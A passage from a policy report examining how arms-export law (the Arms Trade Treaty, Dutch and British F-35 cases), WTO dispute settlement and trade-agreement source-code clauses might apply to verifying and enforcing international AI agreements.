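The treaty has no court, so the closest thing to an outside check on an assessment is a lawsuit in the exporting country. Campaigners brought such lawsuits in the Netherlands and Britain over parts for the F-35 fighter jets that Israel was using in Gaza. Both countries are partners in the American-led programme that builds and maintains the jets.

The Dutch government granted a permanent licence for F-35 parts in 2016. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and Israel's military response, the trade minister reassessed the licence and let deliveries to Israel continue. Oxfam Novib and other organisations went to court and lost at first. On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of humanitarian law and ordered the state to stop the deliveries within seven days. The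 minister complied but appealed, arguing that foreign policy was a matter for the state (Government of the Netherlands, *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts*, 2024).

On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned that order without approving the minister's decision. It held that a minister may reassess an existing licence when circumstances change but does not have to. A minister who does reassess must apply the binding criteria from the treaty and the EU rules, which Dutch law incorporates. The court agreed with the appeal judges that the minister had not properly considered whether there was a clear risk, but held that they should have sent the decision back instead of assessing the risk themselves. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence and said that the claimants could challenge the result in court.

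Ministers reported the result to parliament on 14 November, in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025). A ceasefire had begun in Gaza a week after the judgment, but they said one month was too short to tell whether it would last. They kept Israel excluded from the licence and promised another reassessment within six months. They reassessed the exclusion in May 2026 and kept it.

The campaigners lost the legal argument over who assesses the risk, but direct deliveries to Israel had not resumed. The effect on Israel's aircraft is less certain. The court's order did not cover parts sent from the Netherlands to other countries, and the government's lawyers had argued that the United States would supply Israel anyway, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls. Outsiders cannot check the court-ordered reassessment because ministers refused to give it to parliament,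 saying it contained sensitive information. Their refusal appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister en de Staatssecretaris* (2025).

In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 export licences because it had found a clear risk that Israel would use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. But it exempted F-35 parts that went into the programme's shared supply, including those that might end up in Israel. Ministers in effect decided that the exemption was worth the risk, arguing that cutting off Israel alone would disrupt the whole programme and so harm international peace and security.

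Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, but the High Court in London dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. The judges held that whether Britain should withdraw from a multinational defence programme was a political question for ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters. Parliament had never made the Arms Trade Treaty part of domestic law, and the judges declined to rule on whether the exemption complied with it. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2025, which ended the case.

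Dutch judges would check which test the minister had applied, but not replace the minister's answer with their own. British judges would not enforce the treaty at all. Much of this difference comes from domestic law, so the same promise may be open to challenge in one party's courts but not in another's.

The Dutch ruling also gives governments a reason not to reopen licences. A minister has no duty to apply the criteria to new facts unless the licence is reopened, and reopening it can lead to a court case. The treaty's wording supports the ruling, since under Article 7(7) a government that learns of "new relevant information" is only "encouraged" to reassess. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the Supreme Court for giving much more weight to the wording of the rules than to their purpose. An approach based on purpose might have produced a duty to reassess, because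 a licence with no end date can otherwise remain in force after the facts that justified it have changed.

### Licensing a targeting model

Suppose a company in Spain, a party to the treaty, has trained a model that examines drone video, picks out military vehicles and recommends which to attack. A foreign army fighting rebels near several towns wants to buy it.

If the company builds the model into a guided missile and sells the missile, the treaty applies, because missiles are one of the eight categories it covers. Officials would have to consider how the weapon will work in practice, including how the model chooses targets.

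They would begin with Article 6. Suppose there is no UN embargo on the buyer, and the sale would not violate any other treaty. The army has bombed two markets in the past year, but it says both were accidents. The bombings are a reason for suspicion, but they probably don't amount to knowledge that the army would use these missiles to attack civilians, so Article 6 would not prevent the sale.

Under Article 7, officials would need to know how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose it examines 9,000 civilian vehicles a month and wrongly marks 1% of them, or 90, as targets. If soldiers check every recommendation and catch 80% of these errors, 18 civilian vehicles a month would still be treated as targets.

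The treaty does not set an acceptable number, and officials could not judge the risk from the number alone. Whether a mistaken attack is a serious violation of humanitarian law depends on what the commander knew and what precautions the army took. Officials would therefore want to know how much time soldiers have for each check, whether they can see the original video, and what happens to an officer who overrules the model too often. If the buyer's state is also a party, Article 8 requires it to arrange for relevant information to be provided on request, subject to its own laws.

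The safeguards might include training for the soldiers, a ban on using the missiles near towns, and a rule that two people must approve each attack. Officials would then decide whether an overriding risk remained, and governments that interpret "overriding" differently might reach different decisions.

The treaty is much less useful if the company sells only the model. An army could install the model on drones it already owns, or use it in a command centre to direct artillery. The model is not ammunition or one of the eight kinds of weapon. It might count as a component if the company supplied it with the other parts of a missile, ready for assembly. On its own, it probably does not provide "the capability to assemble" anything. Small Arms Survey notes that early drafts of the treaty listed "technology transfer" among the activities to be regulated. The negotiators left it out.

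Remote access fits the treaty's text even less well. The army could send its video to the company's servers in Spain and receive a list of coordinates. The treaty does not define "export", but early drafts described an international transfer as involving both physical movement of equipment and a change of ownership or control. Remote access involves neither, although the army gets the same help with its attacks.

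Spain could still apply the treaty's test to the model. Parties may control more than the treaty requires, and the EU's common rules on arms exports cover military technology as well as equipment. Whether a model counts as software or technology would depend on the control list. But applying the test would be a choice by Spain or the EU, and another party could license the same model without assessing the risk and still comply with the treaty.

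### What changes when the supplier keeps some control

A company usually has little control over how a buyer uses a tank after delivery. The treaty reflects this by placing most of the exporter's duties before the transfer. The supplier of an AI model, however, may be able to update it, log its use or withdraw it after delivery.

These powers would give officials new safeguards to consider under Article 7. They could require the company to block the model in certain areas, or to send them a record of every recommendation and whether a soldier checked it. If the logs showed after two months that soldiers approved 98% of recommendations in under five seconds, officials would have good evidence that the human check was not working. Exporters of artillery shells are unlikely to get comparable evidence.

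But the treaty would not require them to act on it. Article 7(7) only encourages a reassessment, and the Dutch ruling suggests that a court would not order one. Officials who expected trouble might also prefer not to receive the logs. A government could largely avoid this problem by issuing short licences. If Spain licensed the model for six months at a time, each renewal would be a new authorisation, and officials would have to apply Articles 6 and 7 using whatever they had learned by then. The Dutch government has adopted a similar schedule for F-35 parts.

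An update that enables the model to recognise individual people could change the risk more than the original sale did. If Spain's licence covered the product and all its later versions, the company could send the update without a new assessment. A licence for one specified version would prevent this, but developers may release small corrections every week, so officials would have to decide which changes were large enough to need a new licence.

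The power to withdraw a model could also make governments more willing to approve a risky sale. An official who doubts the buyer may issue the licence because the company can switch the model off later. This safeguard works only if someone is willing to use it, perhaps against an ally during a war. The official would also have to be sure that the buyer had no copy of the weights that worked without the supplier's permission.

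Buyers would have strong reasons to refuse such terms. The logs would show the supplier's government where an army was looking and what it planned to attack, and a remote switch would let that government disable the system during a battle. An army that could buy elsewhere would probably insist on holding the weights itself, so exporters may have the most control after delivery when their buyers have the fewest alternatives.

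## WTO dispute settlement and authorised retaliation

WTO members have agreed to be judged by outsiders, whereas under the Arms Trade Treaty each government judges its own exports. When one WTO member accuses another of breaking a trade agreement, a panel of independent experts examines the complaint. If the loser does not comply with the ruling, the winner can get permission to retaliate. The 166 members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU.

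The WTO has no inspectorate to look for breaches, so a member has to notice any suspected breach that harms it, gather evidence and complain. WTO procedures are therefore a more useful model for judging and responding to breaches than for finding them.

### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a complaint begins with confidential consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all members, for a panel. The body must set one up by the second meeting that has the request on its agenda, unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to. The accused member can therefore delay a panel by only one meeting, whereas any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block action there because decisions need consensus.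 The United States used this delay in November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on additional US duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

A panel normally has three members, who may not be citizens of the countries in dispute unless both sides agree. A summary of the rules by Occidental College says that a panel should usually report within six months and may seek information from "any individual or body". It cannot search an office or compel a witness. In a dispute over subsidies for regional jets, Canada declined to give a panel details of how it had financed some aircraft sales. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, held in 1999 that members have a duty to answer a panel's questions, and that if a member refuses, the panel may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing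 information would have damaged that member's case. The panel had not drawn this inference about Canada, and the Appellate Body let its decision stand, but said that it might have decided differently.

Either side can appeal, but only on points of law. A panel's report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which again happens unless every member objects. The loser then gets time to comply. If an arbitrator has to set the period, the guideline is at most 15 months. A panel, made up of the original panellists if possible, settles any disagreement about whether the loser has complied.

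If the loser still has not complied and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to suspend some of its own obligations towards the loser, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators check whether it is equivalent to the harm. The winner should retaliate in the sector where it was harmed, and may turn to another sector or agreement only if retaliating in the same sector would be impracticable or ineffective. The winner must stop retaliating once the loser complies. A member that breaks a rule for four years and then complies normally faces no penalty for that period.

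### Notifications and peer reviews

Members get some information about each other before any dispute. WTO agreements require them to notify many of their subsidies, technical regulations and other trade measures, and committees of members discuss the notifications. But many governments do not file them. *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a United States paper for the other members, reports that 113 members had not submitted their 2025 subsidy notification by the subsidies committee's last meeting that year. About half had still not submitted notifications for 2021 or 2023. About a third of members had therefore filed for 2025, well below the 61% of Arms Trade Treaty parties that filed in their latest round.

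The American paper blames missed notifications on weak incentives, since a government that fails to notify a measure risks only criticism. It suggests treating notified measures better than unnotified ones. If a government missed a notification and did not correct the mistake when given the chance, members harmed by the measure could immediately protect themselves in proportion to the harm. Members have not adopted this proposal, but a similar rule could give governments a stronger incentive to meet AI reporting commitments.

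Members also review each other's trade policies at regular intervals. The WTO secretariat and the government under review each write a report, then other members ask questions. In October and November 2026 they reviewed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam and Peru. *US trade policy review set for December amid key reform debates* (Kanth, 2026) reports that a review of the United States is already late and is due on 16–18 December. Under the WTO's founding rules, these reviews are not meant as a basis for enforcing obligations, which probably makes governments more forthcoming. The Paris Agreement's expert reviews are also non-punitive. Members still use the WTO reviews to air grievances. At the previous US review, a group of Caribbean states pressed the United States to comply with an old ruling on gambling (Antigua News Room, *OECS calls for US to comply with WTO panel ruling*).

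### Antigua's complaint about online gambling

The gambling case is closer to AI than most trade disputes because the service reached its customers over the internet. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people at the time, had developed an online gambling industry as its income from tourism declined. American federal laws stopped its companies from taking bets from customers in the United States, and in March 2003 Antigua complained that this broke an American promise to open the market.

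The promise was in a list of services that the United States had agreed to open to foreign suppliers. One heading was "other recreational services (except sporting)", and the United States insisted that it had never meant to include gambling. The Appellate Body decided in April 2005 that the heading did include gambling and that banning remote gambling broke the promise. It accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because another law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

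The dates in the last column come from the WTO Center's case summary, *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

| Stage | Time allowed by the rules | Antigua's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant can request a panel | Requested 13 March 2003 |
| Panel | Six months as a rule | Report 10 November 2004 |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | Report 7 April 2005 |
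| Arbitration on the time to comply | 90 days from adoption of the ruling | Report 19 August 2005 |
| Compliance review | 90 days | Report 30 March 2007 |
| Arbitration on retaliation | 60 days from the end of the time to comply | Decision 21 December 2007 |

The United States did not change its laws. In May 2007, after losing the compliance review, it gave notice that it wanted to withdraw gambling from its list of open services, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group. WTO rules allow this if the country compensates the members affected.

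Antigua put its annual losses from the ban at $3.4 billion, while the United States put them at $500,000. The arbitrators settled on $21 million. InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S* explains that they counted only lost business from bets on horse races, because they assumed that the United States could have complied by letting foreign companies take those bets as well.

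They also let Antigua retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, since tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States. Antigua could, for example, sell copies of American music and software without paying the owners. The Dispute Settlement Body gave permission in January 2013, but there is no sign that Antigua has used it.

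Antigua has tried to get a settlement instead. By 2017 it said that the United States owed it some $200 million and had offered about $2 million (New, 2017, *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*). Strictly speaking there is no debt, because the WTO does not impose fines, as USTR, the American government's trade office, said of the award. The $21 million is a limit on what Antigua may take for itself. In January 2025 Antigua thought that a settlement might need "another generation" (Jamaica Observer, 2025, *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*).

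Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, told the UN that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than his country's, according to WIC News' *Browne* (2018). The difference in size probably explains much of the result, because retaliation has worked between large economies. In 2002 arbitrators authorised the EU to retaliate by about $4 billion a year over tax breaks for American exporters. The EU began raising tariffs in March 2004 and increased them slightly each month, and Congress repealed the tax breaks that October. If an AI agreement used the same remedy, the EU could make good use of a favourable ruling, but a small country might get little from one.

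The agenda for the Dispute Settlement Body's October 2026 meeting listed eight rulings that the losing members had still not carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026). One US status report from April 2026, on duties on Japanese steel, was numbered addendum 269. Eight is a small number compared with the more than 600 complaints registered since 1995, but many complaints never reach a ruling, and since 2019 a losing member has been able to stop a ruling from becoming binding.

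### Appeals to an empty court

The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The United States refused to agree to new appointments, and the terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains. A panel's report cannot become binding while an appeal is pending. The losing party can therefore block the report by appealing to a body with nobody to hear the case, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

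In February 2026, the United States appealed a panel ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot function because the United States blocks new appointments to it. The panel had upheld China's complaint that parts of the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law with tax credits for clean energy, broke WTO rules (Zhou 2026, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*). The United States appealed at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On 24 November it blocked them for the 102nd time, despite a proposal from 132 members.

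The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Whether or not all of these are fair, judges applying a vague text will sometimes reach a result that one side did not expect. The United States lost the gambling case largely over the meaning of a five-word heading. The Paris Declaration on AI promises support to evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and a court applying those words would soon face the same accusation.

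Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which uses a clause in the dispute rules that lets two members settle a case by arbitration. Participants agree in advance that appeals between them will go to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. Pauwelyn (2023), in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, describes how it works in light of its first award, from December 2022. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement had 62 members and covered 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil take part, but the United States, India and South Korea do not.

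China and the EU can thus get a final ruling against each other, but in a dispute between China and the United States, either side can block one. Willing states have kept the procedure going, much as some of them adopted export controls that Russia had vetoed at Wassenaar. But an arbitration award binds only the governments that signed up, which include China but not the United States, the other leading AI power.

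Prospects for repairing the Appellate Body are poor. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect it to remain inoperative for years. The ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The wider reform talks since then have had four tracks, none of them on dispute settlement, which members discuss separately. In October members considered making panel reports final, which could end appeals into the void. At that month's formal meeting, the United States objected to the chair summarising members' views from the informal sessions. The wider talks have produced many ideas but little prospect of agreement so far, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*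 (2026), and the next meeting to take stock of them is due on 9 December.

### The security exception

The security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main agreement on goods, would be a problem even for a working appeal court, and it matters a great deal for AI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A member may also withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

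The phrase "it considers" suggests that each state is its own judge. A panel first ruled on how far that discretion extends in Russia–Traffic in Transit. In 2016 Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way through Russia to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia invoked the exception and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision.

In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument but found in Russia's favour. It divided the exception into parts that a panel can check and parts that it should mostly leave to the state:

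1. The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or other emergency, and whether the state took the measure during it.
2. The state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
3. The measure must be plausible as a way of protecting those interests. If it is, the state judges whether it is necessary.

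Relations between Russia and Ukraine had plainly been in an emergency since 2014, and restricting transit across their border was a plausible response. Russia therefore won the case after losing the argument about who may judge. (The ruling did not address who had caused the emergency.)

The United States invoked the same exception less successfully. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and in December 2022 panels ruled for all four. The United States had cited worldwide overcapacity in steelmaking, but the panels did not consider this an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases.

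In its 2026 reform paper, the United States asks members to settle the question with an official interpretation. Each member would decide both whether an action is necessary and whether one of the required situations exists, and a panel could only note that the member had invoked the exception. It argues that litigation over security is "futile", because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks essential to its security. This argument has some merit, since the steel rulings did not persuade Washington to remove the tariffs. But a ruling can still be useful by showing others whether a claim of necessity holds up under outside examination. An official interpretation needs a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the 166 members, and members almost never vote.

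The WTO dispute closest to AI is China's complaint of 12 December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. China argued, among other claims, that the controls broke the rules against restricting exports and discriminating between members, according to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. USTR's document still lists the case as pending, with no panel. China may see little point in winning a ruling that the United States would appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. China also restricts exports of critical minerals, so it might not want a panel to narrow the national security exception.

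If a panel did hear the case, the United States would probably do better to argue that the chips could supply a military establishment than that its rivalry with China is an emergency. A government that had concealed a large training run could likewise say that the run was for defence, and then rely on the information clause to withhold its records from the panel. The panel would find it hard to justify an adverse inference if the agreement itself gave the government a right to withhold them. An AI agreement would therefore need a narrower exception than Article XXI, perhaps one limited to military systems that the government had declared in advance.

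### Who could complain about a shared risk

A trade barrier usually has an obvious victim. If a country promised to have its most capable models tested before release and then let a developer skip the tests, the added risk might fall on everyone, and no particular country would have been harmed yet.

WTO rules presume that a breach has harmed other members, and the accused member must show otherwise. In a dispute over the EU's banana imports, the Appellate Body let the United States bring a complaint although it exported hardly any bananas. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise let any party bring a case.

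The amount of retaliation is a harder problem, because it must be equivalent to the harm. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is

$$10^{-5} \times \$10^{13} = \$100 \text{ million},$$

and a complainant with 2% of the world economy could claim $2 million of it. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the same complainant could claim $200 million. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and arbitrators would have no accident records to consult. In the gambling case the two sides were 6,800 times apart over lost bets, which at least leave some trace in company accounts.

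Arbitrators have sometimes based retaliation on the size of the violation instead of the complainant's losses. In the case over American tax breaks, they applied special rules for export subsidies and set the EU's authorised retaliation at $4 billion based on the size of the subsidy. For AI, the equivalent might be the cost of the training run or the revenue from the untested model. Both are much easier to establish than a share of the harm from an uncertain catastrophe, and a penalty based on revenue would reduce the incentive to cheat.

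It would still be unclear who would bring a complaint. Antigua's gambling companies were losing money and wanted their government to act. A country that complained about a shared risk would pay for the case and might anger a powerful ally, while every other country got the same benefit, so each government might wait for another to go first. An independent prosecutor could bring such cases, but the WTO has never had one, and the United States wants the WTO secretariat to stick to administrative work.

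### How anyone would notice the breach

WTO members can do without inspectors largely because companies detect trade barriers. An exporter knows when customs officers turn its goods away or a foreign law bars customers from buying from it, and it tells its government. Antigua did not need access to American premises because the federal laws it objected to were public.

Some AI breaches would also harm a competitor that could report them. A developer that pays for the required tests, for example, has good reason to complain if it loses a contract to a rival that skipped them. But if a developer conceals a large training run and uses the model only inside the company, its competitors may not know. A complaining government would then have to rely on intelligence, a whistleblower or technical monitoring, and it might be unwilling to show a panel how it found out.

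WTO procedure offers a useful next step once a government has some evidence. Suppose satellite images and electricity records suggest that a data centre has been training a very large model, while its government says that the site serves customers' requests. A panel could ask for logs that would show what the site was doing. If the government refused without a good reason, the panel could count the refusal against it without anyone having to enter the building. A refusal would not be proof, though, because a company may have honest reasons to protect its customers' data and its own code. The panel could first offer to let a neutral expert read the logs and report only whether the training run exceeded the agreed limit.

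### Whether trade retaliation fits

The slowness of WTO dispute settlement would be a serious problem for AI. Antigua waited four years and nine months from its complaint to the arbitrators' decision, far longer than an AI model stays current. Even then, the United States could have restored the lost business by opening its gambling market. A ruling cannot undo a developer's release of a dangerous model's weights, and WTO remedies do not cover past harm. An AI agreement could set shorter deadlines and let a panel order a temporary halt while it considers a case, but a party that ignored the order would face retaliation only later.

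Retaliation is better suited to promises that a state must keep continuously. If a government refused month after month to let evaluators into its laboratories, tariffs could put pressure on it for as long as it refused. But the costs would fall on exporters who have nothing to do with AI and on consumers in the country imposing the tariffs. Antigua's method of suspending intellectual property protection would let a small country hit software companies more directly, but suspending protection for an AI developer's trade secrets might help spread the technology that the agreement was supposed to contain.

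Authorised retaliation also depends on states not retaliating without permission. The dispute rules forbid members to punish breaches on their own, but the United States imposed the duties that Brazil is challenging after investigations under its own trade law. A government that already faces such duties has less to lose from a WTO ruling against it, and one that wants to punish a breach may see no reason to wait for a panel.

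In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different use of trade. An international organisation would certify whether each country supervises civilian AI adequately. Participating states would ban imports of goods made using an uncertified country's AI, and could also withhold specialised chips from that country. No one would have to identify an injured party or calculate the harm, and the restrictions would apply as soon as a country lost its certificate. But customs officers would need a way to tell whether AI from an uncertified country had been used to make a car or a shipment of medicine. A country that faced such a ban could also complain to the WTO, and the states that imposed it might well have to rely on the security exception.

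## Trade-agreement clauses that protect source code

Trade law can also hinder verification. Several trade agreements forbid governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over source code (the instructions that programmers write) as a condition for selling their software. A regulator that wants to check how a foreign developer trained an AI model could therefore breach one of these agreements by asking for the code.

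### Three versions of the clause

The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, took its source-code clause from the earlier TPP, which the United States signed and then abandoned. Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* explains that the remaining countries kept everything in the TPP except a list of suspended provisions. Under the clause, a member may not require access to source code owned by a person or company from another member "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

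Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015), an analysis by the Software Freedom Law Center, concluded that the exclusions are so broad that they leave almost nothing of the rule. It counted any disclosure that a company must make to comply with regulations as an exclusion. That seems to overstate the exclusions. The clause lets a government require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but gives regulators no express right to see the code.

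The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), published by Global Affairs Canada as *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, has a broader ban. The ban is no longer limited to mass-market software, and it also covers algorithms, defined as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A new exception lets regulators and courts require a company to make code or algorithms available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

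It is unclear whether the word "specific" applies to the whole list or only to investigations. If it applies to the whole list, a regulator can examine one named model for a stated reason but cannot routinely collect code from every developer. If it applies only to investigations, routine inspections might be allowed. But a rule that every model must pass a code inspection before anyone can sell it looks very much like the condition of sale that the clause forbids.

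The European Union and Singapore's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026) protects source code but does not mention algorithms. It gives regulators more latitude, because they and the bodies that certify products may still obtain code, before or after a sale, to check whether the software complies with the law. They too must guard against unauthorised disclosure.

| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
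| What the clause protects | Source code of mass-market software | Source code of any software | Source code of any software |
| Algorithms | Not named | Protected if expressed in the source code | Not named |
| A regulator's access to code | No express right | For a "specific" investigation or inspection | For checking compliance, including before sale |
| Weights and training data | Not named | Not named | Not named |

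### Weights, training code and data

A demand for a model's weights probably falls outside all three clauses. Weights are not source code, because no programmer writes them, and the developer keeps them in a separate file. A developer could argue that the weights are part of an algorithm, since the model applies them in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, but the USMCA protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code".

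Oddly, a government may find it legally easier under these clauses to demand a model's weights, the file that lets anyone run the model, than the code that trained it. The negotiators presumably had ordinary software in mind, where the source code is the valuable secret.

Training code is source code on any reading of the clauses. It shows how the developer selected the data and what the training run was set up to do, so an inspector could compare it with the amount of computing the developer declared. The clauses do not stop a regulator from asking for chip logs and electricity records, because these are not source code.

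Training data are not source code, but other digital trade rules affect where a company keeps them. The USMCA bars members from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. A Mexican regulator could ask an American developer for its training records, but probably could not require the developer to keep them on a server in Mexico, where inspectors could reach them without the developer's help.

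### A demand for access before release

Suppose Canadian law barred companies from selling a highly capable AI model until a regulator had examined it, and an American developer wanted to release one there. The regulator could ask to test the model on the developer's servers, to receive a copy of the weights, or to read the training code.

The clauses do not prevent tests in which a regulator only uses the model, and many tests for dangerous abilities need nothing more. The clauses probably do not protect a model's weights either, though the developer would have strong security reasons to refuse to hand over a copy.

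The problem under the USMCA is the training code, which Canada could not safely demand from every American developer as a condition of sale. Its legal position would be stronger if it tested the model first and asked for code only when something looked wrong. For example, if the model did much better on a hacking test than the developer had reported, the regulator could investigate the discrepancy and rely on the exception for specific investigations. Because the regulator would need a suspicion first, it could not use this approach to find problems that the tests had missed.

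Canada might also try to avoid the clause altogether. The USMCA forbids only demands made "as a condition for" import, distribution, sale or use, so it might not cover a separate duty to provide code, enforced by a fine. But a panel could well see that duty as the same demand in another form.

If the developer were Japanese, the CPTPP would apply instead. Its source-code clause covers mass-market software, which probably includes a model that anyone can subscribe to, and has no exception for a regulator that wants to read the code. Canada would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The developer could reply that the demand was unnecessary because inspectors can check some claims without seeing code. Better methods for doing so would weaken Canada's legal argument, but they would also reduce its need for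 the code.

An EU regulator that made the same demand of a Singaporean developer would have the clearest right to the code. It could rely on the exception for checking compliance without waiting for the model to go on sale or for a test to go wrong.

These three agreements restrict fewer inspections than their wording suggests. Each protects only software that belongs to someone from another member, so a government can demand code from its own developers. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Only the USMCA protects American companies as such, and none of the three protects Chinese ones. An AI agreement under which each state inspected its own companies would rarely conflict with these clauses. States that wanted to inspect each other's companies could specify in the AI agreement that it takes priority over their trade commitments to each other.

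### Forced technology transfer and loss of oversight

The main argument for the clauses is that governments can demand source code to help domestic companies copy foreign products. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* notes that some countries require access to source code as a condition of doing business, and that the American trade office treated such demands as part of forced technology transfer in China. The European Commission's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* presents the EU's clause as a safeguard against protectionism.

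AI training code can contain methods that took a company years to develop, and an official who reads it could pass them to a domestic competitor. Legal safeguards against such leaks could also help verification, since a developer that trusts them may be more willing to accept an inspection.

However, China belongs to none of the three agreements. Most of the countries that accepted the clauses were not the ones companies feared, and the Software Freedom Law Center wrote in 2015 that nobody really expected a country to demand the code of mass-market products. Supporters can answer that the rule is spreading. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, points out that countries have copied the USMCA's core digital commitments into agreements that do not include the United States. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021 and would have to accept its clause to be admitted.

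Critics think the clauses restrict regulators too much. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* argues that the USMCA clause could impede AI regulation in all three member countries. EDRi (2025), a European digital rights group, considers such clauses a barrier to software oversight even when they include exceptions. The European consumer organisation's *Key points on EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (BEUC, 2025) accepts that forced disclosure tends to lead to intellectual property theft. But it argues that the law already protects companies' trade secrets, and that the new clause could make laws such as the EU's AI Act harder to enforce.

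CCIA replies that the USMCA rules have proved "sufficiently flexible" for governments to change their laws as markets develop. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, counts the protection of code and algorithms among the agreement's most important commitments.

The wording of the USMCA and the CPTPP supports the critics more than the wording of the EU–Singapore agreement does, but some doubt remains about that agreement too. According to EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, Members of the European Parliament sought clarity on whether its rules on source code and data flows comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but Parliament approved the agreement without it.

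CCIA's point about flexibility would be stronger if governments had tried to inspect AI code without objection, but so far few have tried. A clause can also discourage officials from proposing an inspection, and a count of disputes would miss that effect.

### The American reversal and the e-commerce text

When a group of WTO members began negotiating rules on electronic commerce in 2019, the United States wanted the rules to include a ban on demands for source code. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for that proposal, and for proposals on the free flow of data and where companies store it. The American trade office said it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about how to regulate technology companies.

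The reversal did not change the USMCA's legal rule on source code. The rule was still the same in October 2026, while members were reviewing the agreement, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026). The United States has meanwhile resumed pressing for digital trade commitments. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) cites an analysis of US deals with nine trading partners, in which the United States used the threat of higher tariffs to seek commitments on data flows and the treatment of its digital products. The US position of 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what the country would accept in an AI agreement now.

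The group finished its Agreement on Electronic Commerce in 2024 without a source-code clause. The text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), covers matters such as electronic signatures, spam and consumer protection. The parties may return to unresolved issues in later negotiations. For now, the agreement does not restrict a regulator's power to demand code.

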